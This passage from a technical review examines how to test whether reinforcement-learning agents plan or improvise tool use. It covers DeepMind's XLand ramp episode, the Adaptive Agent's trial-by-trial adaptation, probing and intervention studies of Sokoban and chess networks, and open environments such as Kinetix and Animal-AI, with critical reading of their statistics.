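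Failures in these tests also need careful interpretation. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) lists studies in which great apes did better in the trap tube when they could rake the food in instead of only pushing it, and chimpanzees did better on a related task when they could use a finger instead of a tool. Parrots have failed most versions of the tube task, but *Recent developments in parrot cognition* notes that habits such as favouring one side may hide what the birds understand, and describes a new apparatus that needs no tool. An XLand agent that mishandles the slab may likewise fail for reasons unrelated to whether it had a plan.

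Animal research also shows that a learned routine can look like insight. *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman* describes insight as the rapid, untrained appearance of a complete solution, in contrast to gradual trial and error. The classic example is Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees, which used boxes to reach a hanging banana. The psychologists Robert Epstein and B. F. Skinner tried to reproduce such behaviour in pigeons. The researchers trained the birds in a series of phases before putting them in a new situation, as *Columban Simulation Project 2.0* explains. The pigeons solved a problem similar to Köhler's, and their behaviour looked much like the chimpanzees', according to *The irreconcilability of insight*. A sudden, fluent solution in a new situation can therefore come from earlier training on its parts, although *The irreconcilability of insight* argues that some animal cases withstand this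 objection. Unlike most observers of animals, Epstein knew what his subjects had learned, as does a tester with full training records for an artificial agent.

### Two tests on learning agents

Wenke and colleagues turned the trap tube into a grid world of 12 by 12 squares. The agent sees the whole grid, can move or grasp in four directions, and has 50 steps to use the tool to clear its way to the food. Three kinds of change, which can also occur together, produce seven sets of test worlds:

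- Perceptual changes alter the positions and orientations of things, and the size of the tube.
- Structural changes alter the colours of everything except the agent and the food.
- Symbolic changes swap the tool's properties with those of another object, such as the trap.

Agents with a curiosity bonus needed about 102,000 episodes on average to learn the single training world, and agents without one never learned it. Wenke and colleagues also trained both kinds of agent on worlds that combined all three kinds of change, with these results:

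| Changes in the test worlds | Solved without curiosity bonus | Solved with curiosity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | 0% | 2% |
| Structural | 0% | 0% |
| Perceptual and structural | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic | 35.5% | 40.2% |
| Perceptual and symbolic | 7% | 29.7% |
| Structural and symbolic | 19.4% | 33.1% |
| All three | 4.4% | 24.4% |

Symbolic changes are supposed to require the deepest abstraction, yet agents succeeded almost only when a test set included them. The swap may make the task easier. Wenke and colleagues count position among an object's perceptual properties, so a swap could put the movable tool where part of the tube normally stands, and the agent might then reach the food by pulling the tool aside. The results from the two sets that also include structural changes fit this explanation. A swap can pick the tool itself and change nothing, but without a real swap these two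 sets contain only kinds of world that the agents never solved, so the successes there almost certainly came from real swaps. In the purely symbolic set, a swap that changes nothing leaves the single world of the first experiment, which these agents may also have learned to solve. With possible shortcuts and unchanged worlds in the set, a score of 40% on "symbolic" worlds is poor evidence of symbolic reasoning. A control in which the swap happens but opens no shortcut would have improved the test.

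The structural worlds also test experimentation. When the colours are new, the agent may be unable to tell the trap from the exit by looking, so it has to try one and remember the result. The agents scored 0%, which gives no evidence that they could do this within an episode.

Nguyen and Choe (2020), in *Emergence of Different Modes of Tool Use*, studied a simulated arm that has to pick up a T-, L- or I-shaped tool and drag an object to the bottom of an arena. The arm received rewards for reaching the tool, grasping it and bringing it to the object, so tool use itself wasn't emergent. But no reward specified how to use the tool, and the arm found several ways. In 100 test episodes with each tool, it succeeded in 62 with the T, 50 with the L and 45 with the I, which has no hook. In most of its successes with the I, it swung the tool in a wide sweep so that the object wouldn't slip off. In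 others it batted the object or threw the tool at it. The arm also sometimes knocked the object away by mistake and came back to hook it.

All three tools appeared throughout training, and Nguyen and Choe left tests with unfamiliar tools for later work. The variety in the arm's behavior could therefore come from a set of learned routines, each suited to a tool and a position. The same possibility weakens one argument for improvisation in XLand, which is that DeepMind's clips show agents getting up to the pyramid in several ways. Nguyen and Choe also suggest that the arm may throw the tool when it is about to lose its grip, so a throw that looks ingenious may be a slip.

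The behaviours were classified by watching recordings, and the reported counts show how easily this goes wrong. When the hook of the L pointed away from the object, the arm moved the hook round to the other side in 40% of successes and used the L like an I in 60%, according to the text. The table swaps the two percentages. The text's own breakdown by position agrees with the table, so the table is probably right. The text also gives the sample as 20 episodes, which cannot produce shares such as 52.5% and 3.33%. A tester who relies on labels like "aimed throw" should have two people apply them independently, without knowing which episodes succeeded.

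### What XLand's internal evidence shows

The internal evidence for the ramp episode is the value estimate, which rose once the slab was in place, and a map of the network's activity. Neither is direct evidence about the throw. A tester could check how much the value estimate adds by having a script put a frozen slab against the ledge and then letting the agent see it. If the estimate rises just as sharply, the rise in the filmed episode reflects the sight of a slope, not how the slope got there. If the agent had planned the ramp, the estimate should rise earlier, for example when the agent picks up a long slab near the ledge but not when it picks up a sphere.

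The map is the Kohonen network. Each of its points holds a pattern of numbers of the same length as a record of the agent's activity. For each recorded moment, the program finds the point with the most similar pattern and shifts that point, and to a lesser extent its neighbours, towards the recorded activity. Stooke and colleagues then coloured each point by the share of its moments that had some property:

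$$c_{p,i} = \frac{\text{moments at point } i \text{ with property } p}{\text{all moments at point } i}$$

A property counted as represented if the colours alone could identify it with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on moments with and without the property, so guessing scores 50%. The agent's memory, its encoding of the goal, and the goal-attention module each had a separate map. The memory map showed whether the agent was holding something and whether the episode had just begun. The goal map distinguished cases where one condition was missing from those where several were. No map showed the state of every condition in the goal, including those in options the agent wasn't pursuing. This suggests that the agent mainly tracks what matters for its current option.

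All of these properties describe the agent's present situation. The value estimate predicts future reward, but it is a single number and doesn't specify which actions lead to that reward. An agent lifting a slab could represent all of these properties without representing that the slab could become a ramp. Recognising a solution requires telling good situations from bad ones when they arise, and planning also requires representing a situation that doesn't exist yet.

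The same recordings could support a better test if the labels were based on what the agent does later. A researcher could take the moments just before the agent throws a slab, label each by whether the agent climbs that slab within the next ten seconds, and check whether the network's activity predicts the label better than the image alone does.

Even if an agent's internal states predict its future positions, it may not be acting on a plan. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to find food and water and avoid predators in a large generated world. The agents explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food. The researchers tested whether the agents' internal states could predict their future positions, and they fairly describe the behaviour as "planning-like". But an agent's position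 a few steps ahead may be predictable simply because it is walking in a certain direction. Showing that it acts on a plan requires changing the plan and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

### Changing the plan inside the agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model for predicting what its actions will do. The researchers define an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

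The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's activity. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had computed something about the agent's future moves. The predicted moves usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate when the agent was made to wait five steps before moving. In some levels, the agent started with an obvious route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one that worked.

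The decisive test used levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the required direction at the start of the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

| Intervention | Agent took the long route: probe's patterns | Agent took the long route: random patterns |
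|---|---|---|
| On the agent's own path | 90–99%, depending on the layer | 28–34% |
| On the path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

Random interference alone made the agent take the long way round in up to a third of cases, so a 30% success rate would have proved nothing without a control.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a network of the same type more closely and found 59 channels that store the planned moves directly. When they erased the memory in these channels at each step, the agent's solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. They also traced how the network extends a route forwards from a box and backwards from a target, and how it abandons a route that hits a wall. The connections that extend routes encode where a move leads, so training had produced part of a world model that nobody had built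 in. The main mechanisms reappeared in four other trained networks. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes were predictive but not fully causal, because they also picked up activity that accompanies the plan without driving it. Editing the channels succeeded in changing the agent's planned movements in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for editing through a probe.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) showed that in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess network, activity on the squares of future moves has an unusually large effect on the choice of the current move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that this look-ahead can reach up to seven moves but varies strongly with the position. A network may therefore plan in some situations and rely on habit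 in others, which is a reason to test for planning in the ramp world itself.

A network can also find a solution and not use it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied chess puzzles that Leela solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output. Its look-ahead works normally in these positions, but a learned preference for safe moves overrides it. Steering the network against that preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, report a similar gap in language-model agents. In 34% to 58% of the states in a navigation task, the agents picked a worse action even though a probe could read the better one from their activity. A value curve is thus an unreliable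 guide to why an agent acted, and an agent that fails to build a ramp may still have known how.

None of this shows that the XLand agent plans. A Sokoban agent sees the entire board, its moves have predictable results, and its network is laid out like the board, which makes a plan easier for the agent to form and for researchers to find. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The analysis is also hard to automate. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI research agents the same question and a trained Sokoban agent, but not the published findings. On average, the team rediscovered 75.8% of those findings. It did better at probing than at interventions, and did not discover that the Sokoban agent searches from both ends.

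The two-ledge XLand world would suit an intervention. Researchers could train a probe on the agent's network activity just before each throw to predict which ledge the slab will end up against. They could then add the pattern for the other ledge to that activity and compare the effect with that of random patterns. They should also check what the agent does after the throw. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of language models, requires that a planned word affect the words leading up to it as well as the final choice. By the same standard, an agent with a plan should throw the slab at the other ledge and then go there to climb it. If only the throw changes, the probe has found the agent's aim, but the climb may still be a habit triggered by seeing a slope.

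## Measuring what further experience adds

An agent that fails on its first visit to the world with no ramp might succeed on its third, or after half an hour of training there. Neither result would show that it could have improvised a ramp then. A tester therefore has to record how much experience of the test world an agent had before it succeeded, and whether that experience changed its weights.

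### First attempts, repeated attempts and further training

| Measure | What the agent can draw on | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Success at first sight | Its training and what it sees at the start | Trained behaviour works in the new task as it is |
| Adaptation within an episode | Also the results of its own actions so far | The agent can use what it finds out before the world resets |
| Adaptation across trials | Also its memory of earlier attempts, with unchanged weights | The agent can learn a task from a few attempts |
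| Fine-tuning | Weights that change through practice on the task | Earlier training makes the task quicker to learn |

A zero-shot score combines the top two rows. The XLand agent shuffled three cubes for 50 seconds before it found the right arrangement. It was adapting within an episode, but its result counts as zero-shot. Recording when the agent began receiving reward helps to separate the two.

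*Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) calls adaptation without weight changes "in-context" and contrasts it with "in-weights" learning. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent for in-context adaptation by giving it several attempts at each of many tasks. In its simplest form, the aim is to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i\right]$$

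where m is a task, k is the number of attempts and R_i is the reward from attempt i. An attempt that earns nothing can still pay off if it reveals something that raises later rewards. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same total, the return over the first k attempts, as a way to evaluate such agents. For a test of learning, it is better to report each attempt separately, since a high total may only mean that the agent was good from the start.

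Measuring whether the agent ever succeeds is misleading too. An agent that has a 30% chance of success on every attempt and learns nothing will still succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time, even though its success rate on the fifth attempt is still 30%. A useful control is to wipe the agent's memory between attempts, which should remove any improvement that depends on remembering earlier attempts.

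### Fine-tuning the XLand agent

Stooke and colleagues fine-tuned the final XLand agent on several of the hand-written tasks for 100 million steps each. They dropped population-based training and dynamic task generation, and did not tune the settings. Training took about 30 minutes per task but covered about 111,000 full episodes, or 154 days of play at normal speed. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch for the same number of steps.

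| Agent | Average score, as a share of 900 | Rewarded steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the task | 9% | 81 |
| XLand agent, zero-shot | 39% | 351 |
| XLand agent, fine-tuned | 77% | 693 |

The bound of 900 assumes reward at every step of an episode. An agent that first has to walk somewhere or move something cannot reach it. If the best possible policy needs 150 steps to reach the goal, the true maximum is 750, and 693 rewarded steps would be 92% of that. The percentages are therefore minimum estimates of how close each agent came to the best possible policy.

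Stooke and colleagues also report an average improvement of 340% over zero-shot performance, although the average score only about doubled. Both figures can be right if the 340% is an average of the percentage gains on individual tasks. Suppose fine-tuning raises one task from 20 rewarded steps to 200 and another from 600 to 720. The gains are 900% and 20%, which average 460%, but the combined score rises by only 48%. A few tasks with very low starting scores can produce most of the average gain. The zero-shot score of 39% is well below the 65% that the agent averaged on the hand-written tasks, so the tasks chosen for fine-tuning were probably harder for the agent than most.

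The written account of the fine-tuning experiment names only one task, Make Follow Easy, so it doesn't establish whether any tool-use tasks were included. In Make Follow Easy, a co-player follows the agent, and the agent has to lead it to a particular floor. The agent never earned reward there zero-shot, but did so consistently after fine-tuning. Anyone citing the experiment as evidence about tool use should check the task labels on the paper's chart and use the score for the relevant task instead of the average.

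Even a large gain on a tool-use task would show only that the earlier training had supplied something useful. Hide-and-seek training failed to do so for OpenAI's agents in the shelter task. For the XLand tasks in general, the comparison with training from scratch supports the conclusion that earlier training helped. But DeepMind overstates the result when it announces that agents trained from scratch "cannot learn these tasks at all". The paper reports that these agents failed in most of the tasks, and their average of 9% means that at least one of them earned some reward.

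Fine-tuning can also miss an ability that the agent nearly has, because reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reinforce. An agent that solves a task once in 10,000 episodes will succeed about 11 times during fine-tuning, and training may build on that, but an agent that solves it once in a million has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at all.

### The Adaptive Agent and its hidden rules

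*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepMind's next XLand agent, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), which was trained to learn from repeated attempts. Its worlds come from XLand 2.0, which keeps the landscapes of the original but adds production rules. When a rule's condition becomes true, the objects in the condition are replaced by new ones listed in the rule. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube and a new black cube.

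A task can keep the agent from seeing a whole rule, a particular object wherever the rules mention it, or the relation that triggers a rule. In the last case the agent knows which two objects matter but has to find out by experiment whether they must touch, be near each other or do something else.

The program that generates single-player tasks works backwards from the goal:

1. It draws a goal with one relation between two things, such as the player holding a black cube.
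2. It adds a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in order to obtain the objects in the goal.
3. It places the starting objects in the world with up to ten distractors that the chain doesn't need.
4. It adds dead-end rules, which can use up an object the player needs and so make the task unsolvable until the world resets.
5. It chooses at random what to hide.

This can produce at least 10^40 different tasks. The goals no longer mention floors, so AdA, unlike the earlier agent, had no training goals that rewarded it for getting an object onto a particular floor. AdA also receives its previous reward as an input, which the earlier agent did not.

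An attempt, which Bauer and colleagues call a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. In training, an episode had one to six trials of the same task. After each trial, the simulator resets the world to the same starting state, except that the agent may face a different direction. The agent's memory carries over until the episode ends.

### How AdA remembers and what it practised

AdA's memory is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. At each step, the network combines the image, the goal, the visible parts of the rules, the time left, and the previous action and reward into one list of numbers. The transformer then compares this list with stored information from earlier steps and uses whatever is relevant. Each of its six layers stores information from 300 earlier steps. Because that information also reflects steps before those 300, the memory can in theory reach back 1,800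 steps, or six trials of the maximum length.

When Bauer and colleagues replaced the transformer with an ordinary recurrent network, which keeps only one running summary of the past, the agent did not adapt. Letting the recurrent network look back at selected earlier moments restored most of the lost performance.

The researchers compared two ways of choosing training tasks. One extends XLand's earlier filter but compares the agent with a player that does nothing instead of one that acts at random. The other is Prioritized Level Replay, which here ranks tasks by the error in the agent's value estimate at each step:

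$$f_t = \left| r_t + \gamma \hat{v}_{t+1} - \hat{v}_t \right|$$

where v̂ is the value estimate. The score for a task uses only the last trial, because errors in earlier trials may just mean that the agent is exploring. Both methods did much better than drawing tasks evenly, and Prioritized Level Replay did best, especially with many trials. The final agents used it.

AdA also spent its first 4 billion steps learning partly from a smaller, already trained teacher, a method called distillation. The teacher trained for 25 billion steps and the single-player AdA for 100 billion, which together took about five weeks. Distillation mattered most for large networks. Without it, a transformer with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million, but with a 23-million-parameter teacher it did clearly better.

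AdA's adaptation should be interpreted in light of this training, in which it practised combining unfamiliar objects and trying again after dead ends across billions of steps. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) describes the aim of meta-reinforcement learning as rapid adaptation to new tasks from the training distribution. When AdA works out a hidden rule that is new to it, it has already practised looking for hidden rules.

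### One task, trial by trial

In the hand-written task Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent has to hold a black cube, but the world contains none. One of the two hidden rules creates the cube, and the other destroys objects needed to make it. The agent can see only part of the world at a time, and there are drops it can't climb back up.

In the first trial, AdA picks up objects and tries combining them. It may trigger the right rule and get the cube, or trigger the wrong one and get no reward until the reset. In the second trial all the objects are back, and AdA remembers what happened, so it can try a different combination if it hit a dead end. Once it has found the solution, it collects and combines the right objects faster in later trials, so it holds the cube for more of each trial. With eight trials, its score in the last one is close to that of an agent fine-tuned on the task.

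Most of the published pictures show the final trials of separate episodes with different numbers of trials, so they don't show one agent's progress. They would be misleading if AdA behaved differently when it was told that more trials were coming. But on the generated test tasks, its first-trial scores were almost identical whether it had one trial or eight.

That result also suggests that AdA doesn't give up early reward to learn more for later. Bauer and colleagues offer two explanations: giving up early reward may not help in these tasks, or training discouraged it by counting every trial's reward and discounting later ones. They describe AdA's exploration as "hypothesis-driven", but its behaviour in this task would also fit a simpler habit of trying untested pairs and repeating whatever led to reward.

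A group of four tasks called Same Signature is a stronger test of learning. Bauer and colleagues write on the project's website that all four look identical at the start, with the same world, objects and number of hidden rules. One requires a single match of colours, while another requires three rules in order. No fixed opening can suit all four, so an agent that does well in every one must have responded to what happened.

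### Results by number of trials

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks that it had never trained on, with 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 trials. They scored it by dividing its last-trial reward by the best last-trial reward of an agent fine-tuned on the test tasks. AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the tasks. The largest gain came between one trial and two, but its scores kept rising up to 13 trials, more than twice as many as in any training episode. With one trial, it did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt hadn't reduced its zero-shot performance.

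Performance did not improve beyond 13 trials. Agents trained on up to 24 trials kept improving for much longer, in episodes that could last over 30 minutes. A longer memory increased this effect but did not help by itself. The agents therefore seem to have used information from more than their most recent trial, which counts against the simplest version of the habit described above.

A separate version of AdA, trained for two players, adapted on almost 90% of its test tasks. In one hand-written task, two copies of this agent stood on opposite sides of a wall and learned over several trials to divide the work of passing objects across it.

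The researchers also had 100 people play the 30 single-player hand-written tasks after completing 23 practice tasks. Because people remember tasks they have played, each person played each task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. This left about 19 results for each combination of task and number of trials. The median scores of people and AdA rose at similar rates, and AdA's rose faster at some points. The comparison is imperfect because the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, but saw a much sharper image than the agent did. "Human timescale" also refers only to the test, since AdA's 100 billion training steps amount to more than 400 years of play.

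A median over 30 tasks barely reflects performance on the hardest few. AdA could score zero on five of the 30, including every task that needed a tool, and still have a high median.

When Bauer and colleagues ran one agent on one task many times, its score varied by chance with a standard deviation as high as 0.43, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible. The standard deviation of a 50-run average was at most 0.06. They used 50 runs for every combination of task and number of trials. The published account of the ramp test doesn't report this kind of repetition. According to the website, its videos show common patterns of behaviour and don't represent every episode.

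### Network size, memory and variety of tasks

| What the researchers increased | Range | Effect on generated test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer size | 6 million to 265 million parameters | Higher scores, with larger gains when the agent had more trials |
| Memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher scores, mainly with more trials and on the hardest tasks |
| Number of training tasks | 200 million to 25 billion | Higher scores, with a larger gain for the bigger network |

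Larger networks also take more computation to run. When Bauer and colleagues gave each size the same total computation, scores peaked at around 57 million transformer parameters and fell for larger networks. The peak may partly reflect inefficient code. When they counted only the computation for updating the networks, larger ones still did better.

The variety of landscapes mattered separately from the number of tasks. Some agents trained in a single empty room, with thousands of different starting positions for the objects to keep the number of tasks equal. Their scores fell when the transformer had more than 42 million parameters. For agents trained in varied landscapes, scores kept rising up to 75 million parameters, the largest size tested there. However, the two groups had different teachers, so the landscapes may not explain the whole difference.

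All of these scores come from tasks made by the training generator. They are good evidence that a bigger agent with more varied training gets better at finding hidden rules, but they don't show that increasing size and variety would also help it find a new use for an object.

### The tasks that needed a tool

The hand-written task closest to tool use is Spacer Tool. The agent has to bring two objects close together, but lifting either one or touching it with the agent's body destroys it. The solution is to push them together with a third object. People could solve this task, but AdA could not. Bauer and colleagues call such a situation "extremely rare in XLand", so AdA may have met a few similar tasks in training.

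AdA also failed Transform to Transport, where the objects are just as fragile. The task requires no tool, but the agent has to solve it indirectly by turning one of the objects into something it can carry, moving it, and turning it back.

Further experience didn't help with either task. The agent that the researchers had fine-tuned on the hand-written tasks also failed both, perhaps because it never had a success to learn from. The researchers then had an expert human demonstrate each task by controlling AdA's body for the first trial while AdA's memory recorded what happened. AdA took over for the remaining trials but still failed both tasks, which Bauer and colleagues suggest may be too far from its training distribution.

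Demonstrations did work in a simpler case. In a task with a yellow cube down the right-hand path, AdA tended to explore only the left-hand path for several trials, even though it earned no reward there. After one demonstration, it reliably took the right-hand path. It had the necessary skills but hadn't tried the other path, whereas with Spacer Tool even seeing a solution was not enough.

The paper's conclusion lists tool use among the kinds of adaptation that AdA shows, but AdA's results on the only single-player task named after a tool do not support this. None of the 58 hand-written tasks requires an agent to climb on a movable object, so AdA's results don't show whether repeated attempts would help with a missing ramp.

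### Work since the Adaptive Agent

The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls AdA the state of the art in meta-reinforcement learning. Much of the later work uses simpler worlds and studies how agents can adapt with less data or a longer memory. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) trains an agent on stored data and tests it on tasks where a robot arm must reach a point, push a block to a target, or pick up an object and place it. The positions change from task to task, but the object to be moved is part of the goal, so the agent doesn't need to find a use for anything else.

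*METTA* (2026) tests agents on whole families of manipulation tasks that were absent from training. It also tests them on movement and on mazes that give reward only at the goal. An unfamiliar family is a harder test than a new target position, but an agent can succeed at a new manipulation task without improvising a tool.

Other researchers have studied the same question in language models. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a model over several episodes of games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests it on others, including Mastermind and Maze. These games require the model to learn from its attempts, but have no physical objects to use. Epoch AI's *Our latest benchmark suggests AI struggles to learn from experience* reports little evidence of improvement when AI systems repeatedly play the complex board game Earthborne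 Rangers.

BuilderBench is more relevant to improvised tool use because it is meant for embodied agents facing tasks well beyond those they have practised. Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach report in *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* that current agents struggle with it.

None of these works gives an agent like AdA several attempts at a world with no ramp. Such a test could borrow the design of the Same Signature tasks. Two worlds would look identical, each with a black slab and a yellow slab below a ledge. In one world, a hidden rule would make the black slab vanish near a fixed marker beside the ledge, and in the other, the yellow slab would vanish there. An agent that learned from its attempts should switch slabs after a failure and start with the right one in the next trial. To check whether the agent had learned more than a route, the tester could move the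 ledge and the marker between trials and see whether it still chose the right slab and propped it in the new place.

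## Repeating the test in other simulated worlds

XLand's source code isn't public, so nobody outside DeepMind can repeat the ramp test in its original form. Kinetix, Animal-AI and the Virtual Tools game are open environments that can substitute for parts of it. Their designers didn't set out to test whether an agent will use an object in a way that never helped it in training. Most recent research on new tools instead tests whether a robot can use a tool it hasn't handled before.

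### New tools in work from 2025 and 2026

*SimToolReal* (2026) trains a single policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, then uses it on real tools, from thin markers to thick hammers, without further training. It reports strong results over 120 real-world trials with 12 objects from six categories, but the trials are spread over 24 tasks, or about five per task. Even five successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%. The researchers also built the policy for tool use, so its success shows that tool handling transfers to new tools, but not that a robot can discover that an object is a tool.

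In *A$^2$-VLA* (2026), a software agent rebuilds an unfamiliar tool in simulation, tries out ways of using it there and passes the refined settings to a pretrained robot policy. The real robot's first attempt therefore comes after practice with a copy of the tool, and a tester would have to count the simulated attempts as experience. The three test tasks are moving a keyring between pegs, cutting sand and retrieving a plate.

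*ToolDex* (2026) finds that models trained on images and text are good at naming plausible tools for a job but often fail to mark where the tool is in the picture. The naming score is generous, though, because a model may list several tools and is counted correct if any of them matches the one a person used. A model that listed every object in view would get a perfect score.

### Kinetix: generated physics puzzles in two dimensions

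Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Kinetix*, build every level from circles, convex polygons, joints and thrusters, with gravity, friction and collisions. The agent has no body of its own. It controls all the motors and thrusters in the scene, which may form a car in one level and a robot arm in the next. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. Success earns 1 and touching red costs 1. There is also a small reward for closing the distance d between green and blue:

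$$R_t^{d} = \kappa\,(d_t - d_{t+1})$$

where κ sets the size of this reward. Moving away from the goal therefore costs the agent something, even when it is the right thing to do. In the main experiments the agent receives a full list of the shapes with their positions, speeds and masses, so it needs no memory and never has to search.

The generator adds shapes one at a time, either loose or attached to others, and discards levels that get solved even if the agent does nothing. It can't determine whether a level is solvable, so during training a program regularly tries 12,288 random levels and keeps the 1,024 with the highest learnability, which removes those the agent never solves.

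The test set consists of 74 hand-made levels: 10 small, 24 medium and 40 large. The agent doesn't train on them, but they aren't clearly out of distribution, because Matthews and colleagues state that the generator could produce them. An exact copy is extremely unlikely, but the same type of problem could be fairly common, and they don't estimate how common.

After 5 billion training steps, the agents solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones without having trained on them, while progress on the large levels was slow and uneven. The level most relevant to improvisation is Car-Ramp, where a car has to back away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level didn't reach the goal once in a billion steps. The general agent, which had never seen the level, succeeded in about 5% of attempts, and reliably after a little fine-tuning. This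 is good evidence that varied training can help an agent find a useful detour that it would miss if trained on the level alone. But the evidence comes from a single pretrained agent, and general training had this kind of advantage on only two of the 74 levels. The level also supplies the ramp, so the agent didn't have to make one.

In *DeepPHY*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2025) gave the same 74 levels to 16 vision-language models, which saw pictures of the scene and chose up to 16 actions per episode. They ran each model with two prompts, with and without labels on the motors and thrusters. The table gives the best result across all models and settings.

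| Levels | Random player, without and with labels | Best model result |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 30%, 35% | 70% |
| Medium | 31%, 40% | 50% |
| Large | 11%, 7% | 14% |
| All | 20%, 21% | 27% |

A random player ignores labels, so the difference between 31% and 40% on the medium levels is noise. The best model result is also the highest of 64 noisy scores, which exaggerates the models' lead. That lead is large only on the small levels, and there are just ten of those. The newest of these models date from mid-2025, so the table is now more useful as a warning about noise than as a measure of what AI can do.

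Other researchers use the hand-made levels for training. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) trains agents on 20 of the medium levels, one after another, so its results measure learning rather than zero-shot ability.

Kinetix keeps much of the physical freedom that a ramp test needs. Loose shapes can slide, tip over and come to rest against each other, and a motorised arm could push a plank against a ledge. Training also takes little compute, with a billion steps on large levels taking about 14 hours on one graphics card. But keeping a kind of obstacle out of training is hard. In XLand, a program can use a map of tiles to check whether a place is reachable, whereas in Kinetix this depends on how everything in the scene moves. Matthews and colleagues call unsolvable levels "largely intractable to determine". A tester would need a cruder rule, such as banning loose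 shapes from training levels with a raised goal.

### Animal-AI: tests adapted from animal research

Animal-AI is closer to what an XLand agent experiences. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a 3D arena of 40 by 40 units, simulated with the Unity engine. The agent is a ball one unit across that sees only what is in front of it. It can move forwards or backwards, turn, and push blocks, hollow boxes and U- or L-shaped objects, but it can't lift, throw or jump. All the ramps are fixed. One test is a version of the trap tube. In another, the agent has to use a U-shaped block to pull food out of a zone that ends the episode on contact.

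There is no standard training distribution. Researchers write files that list every object with its size and position, and a small program can generate variations. Without a standard, papers are harder to compare, but a tester can decide exactly what training contains.

The standard test set has 900 tasks in ten levels, with three variants of each of 300 designs. In the last level, causal reasoning, the agent can get the food only by using movable objects. The organisers of a 2019 competition kept all the tasks secret until the entrants had finished their agents. Now that the tasks are public, a score means little without a description of the training. Voudouris and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, Dreamer-v3 and PPO, on one variant of every design and tested them on all three, so a third of the test tasks were exact copies of training tasks.

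Even so, Dreamer-v3 would have come only 25th out of 64 in the competition. A hand-written program that steers towards visible food would have come 27th, an agent that acts at random 60th, and PPO 61st. An overall score on this test set is poor evidence of physical reasoning, since a simple steering rule does almost as well as a modern learning algorithm. In the human baseline, from *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022), 59 children aged six to ten did significantly better than the best competition entries, although they too found causal reasoning hard.

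*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models from that year on the 40 tasks the children had played. The models solved some of the simplest tasks and very few of the hardest. They had to write short movement scripts and received no new image until a script had finished, so a model that turned all the way around could miss food beside it. Some failures may therefore reflect clumsy control.

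### The Virtual Tools game: choosing and placing one object

In *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019) almost entirely remove the problem of control. The player sees a still 2D scene and three unfamiliar objects, and places one of the objects in the scene. The physics then starts, and the player wins if a red object ends up in a green area. After a failure, the scene resets and the player can try again. In the first experiment, 94 people each played 14 of the 20 levels. They solved 81% on average, with about 4.5 attempts per level.

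The researchers compared them with a model that imagines the results of a placement before trying it:

1. It picks a movable object in the scene and considers placing a tool above or below it.
2. It simulates the placement four times, with random errors in how collisions turn out.
3. It scores the placement by how much closer the red object gets to the green area than it would without a tool.
4. It acts if the score is good enough, or takes the best idea so far after five proposals.
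5. It uses both the imagined and the real results to choose what to consider next.

If d is the closest the red object comes to the green area, the score in step 3 is

$$r = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{with tool}}}{d_{\text{without tool}}}$$

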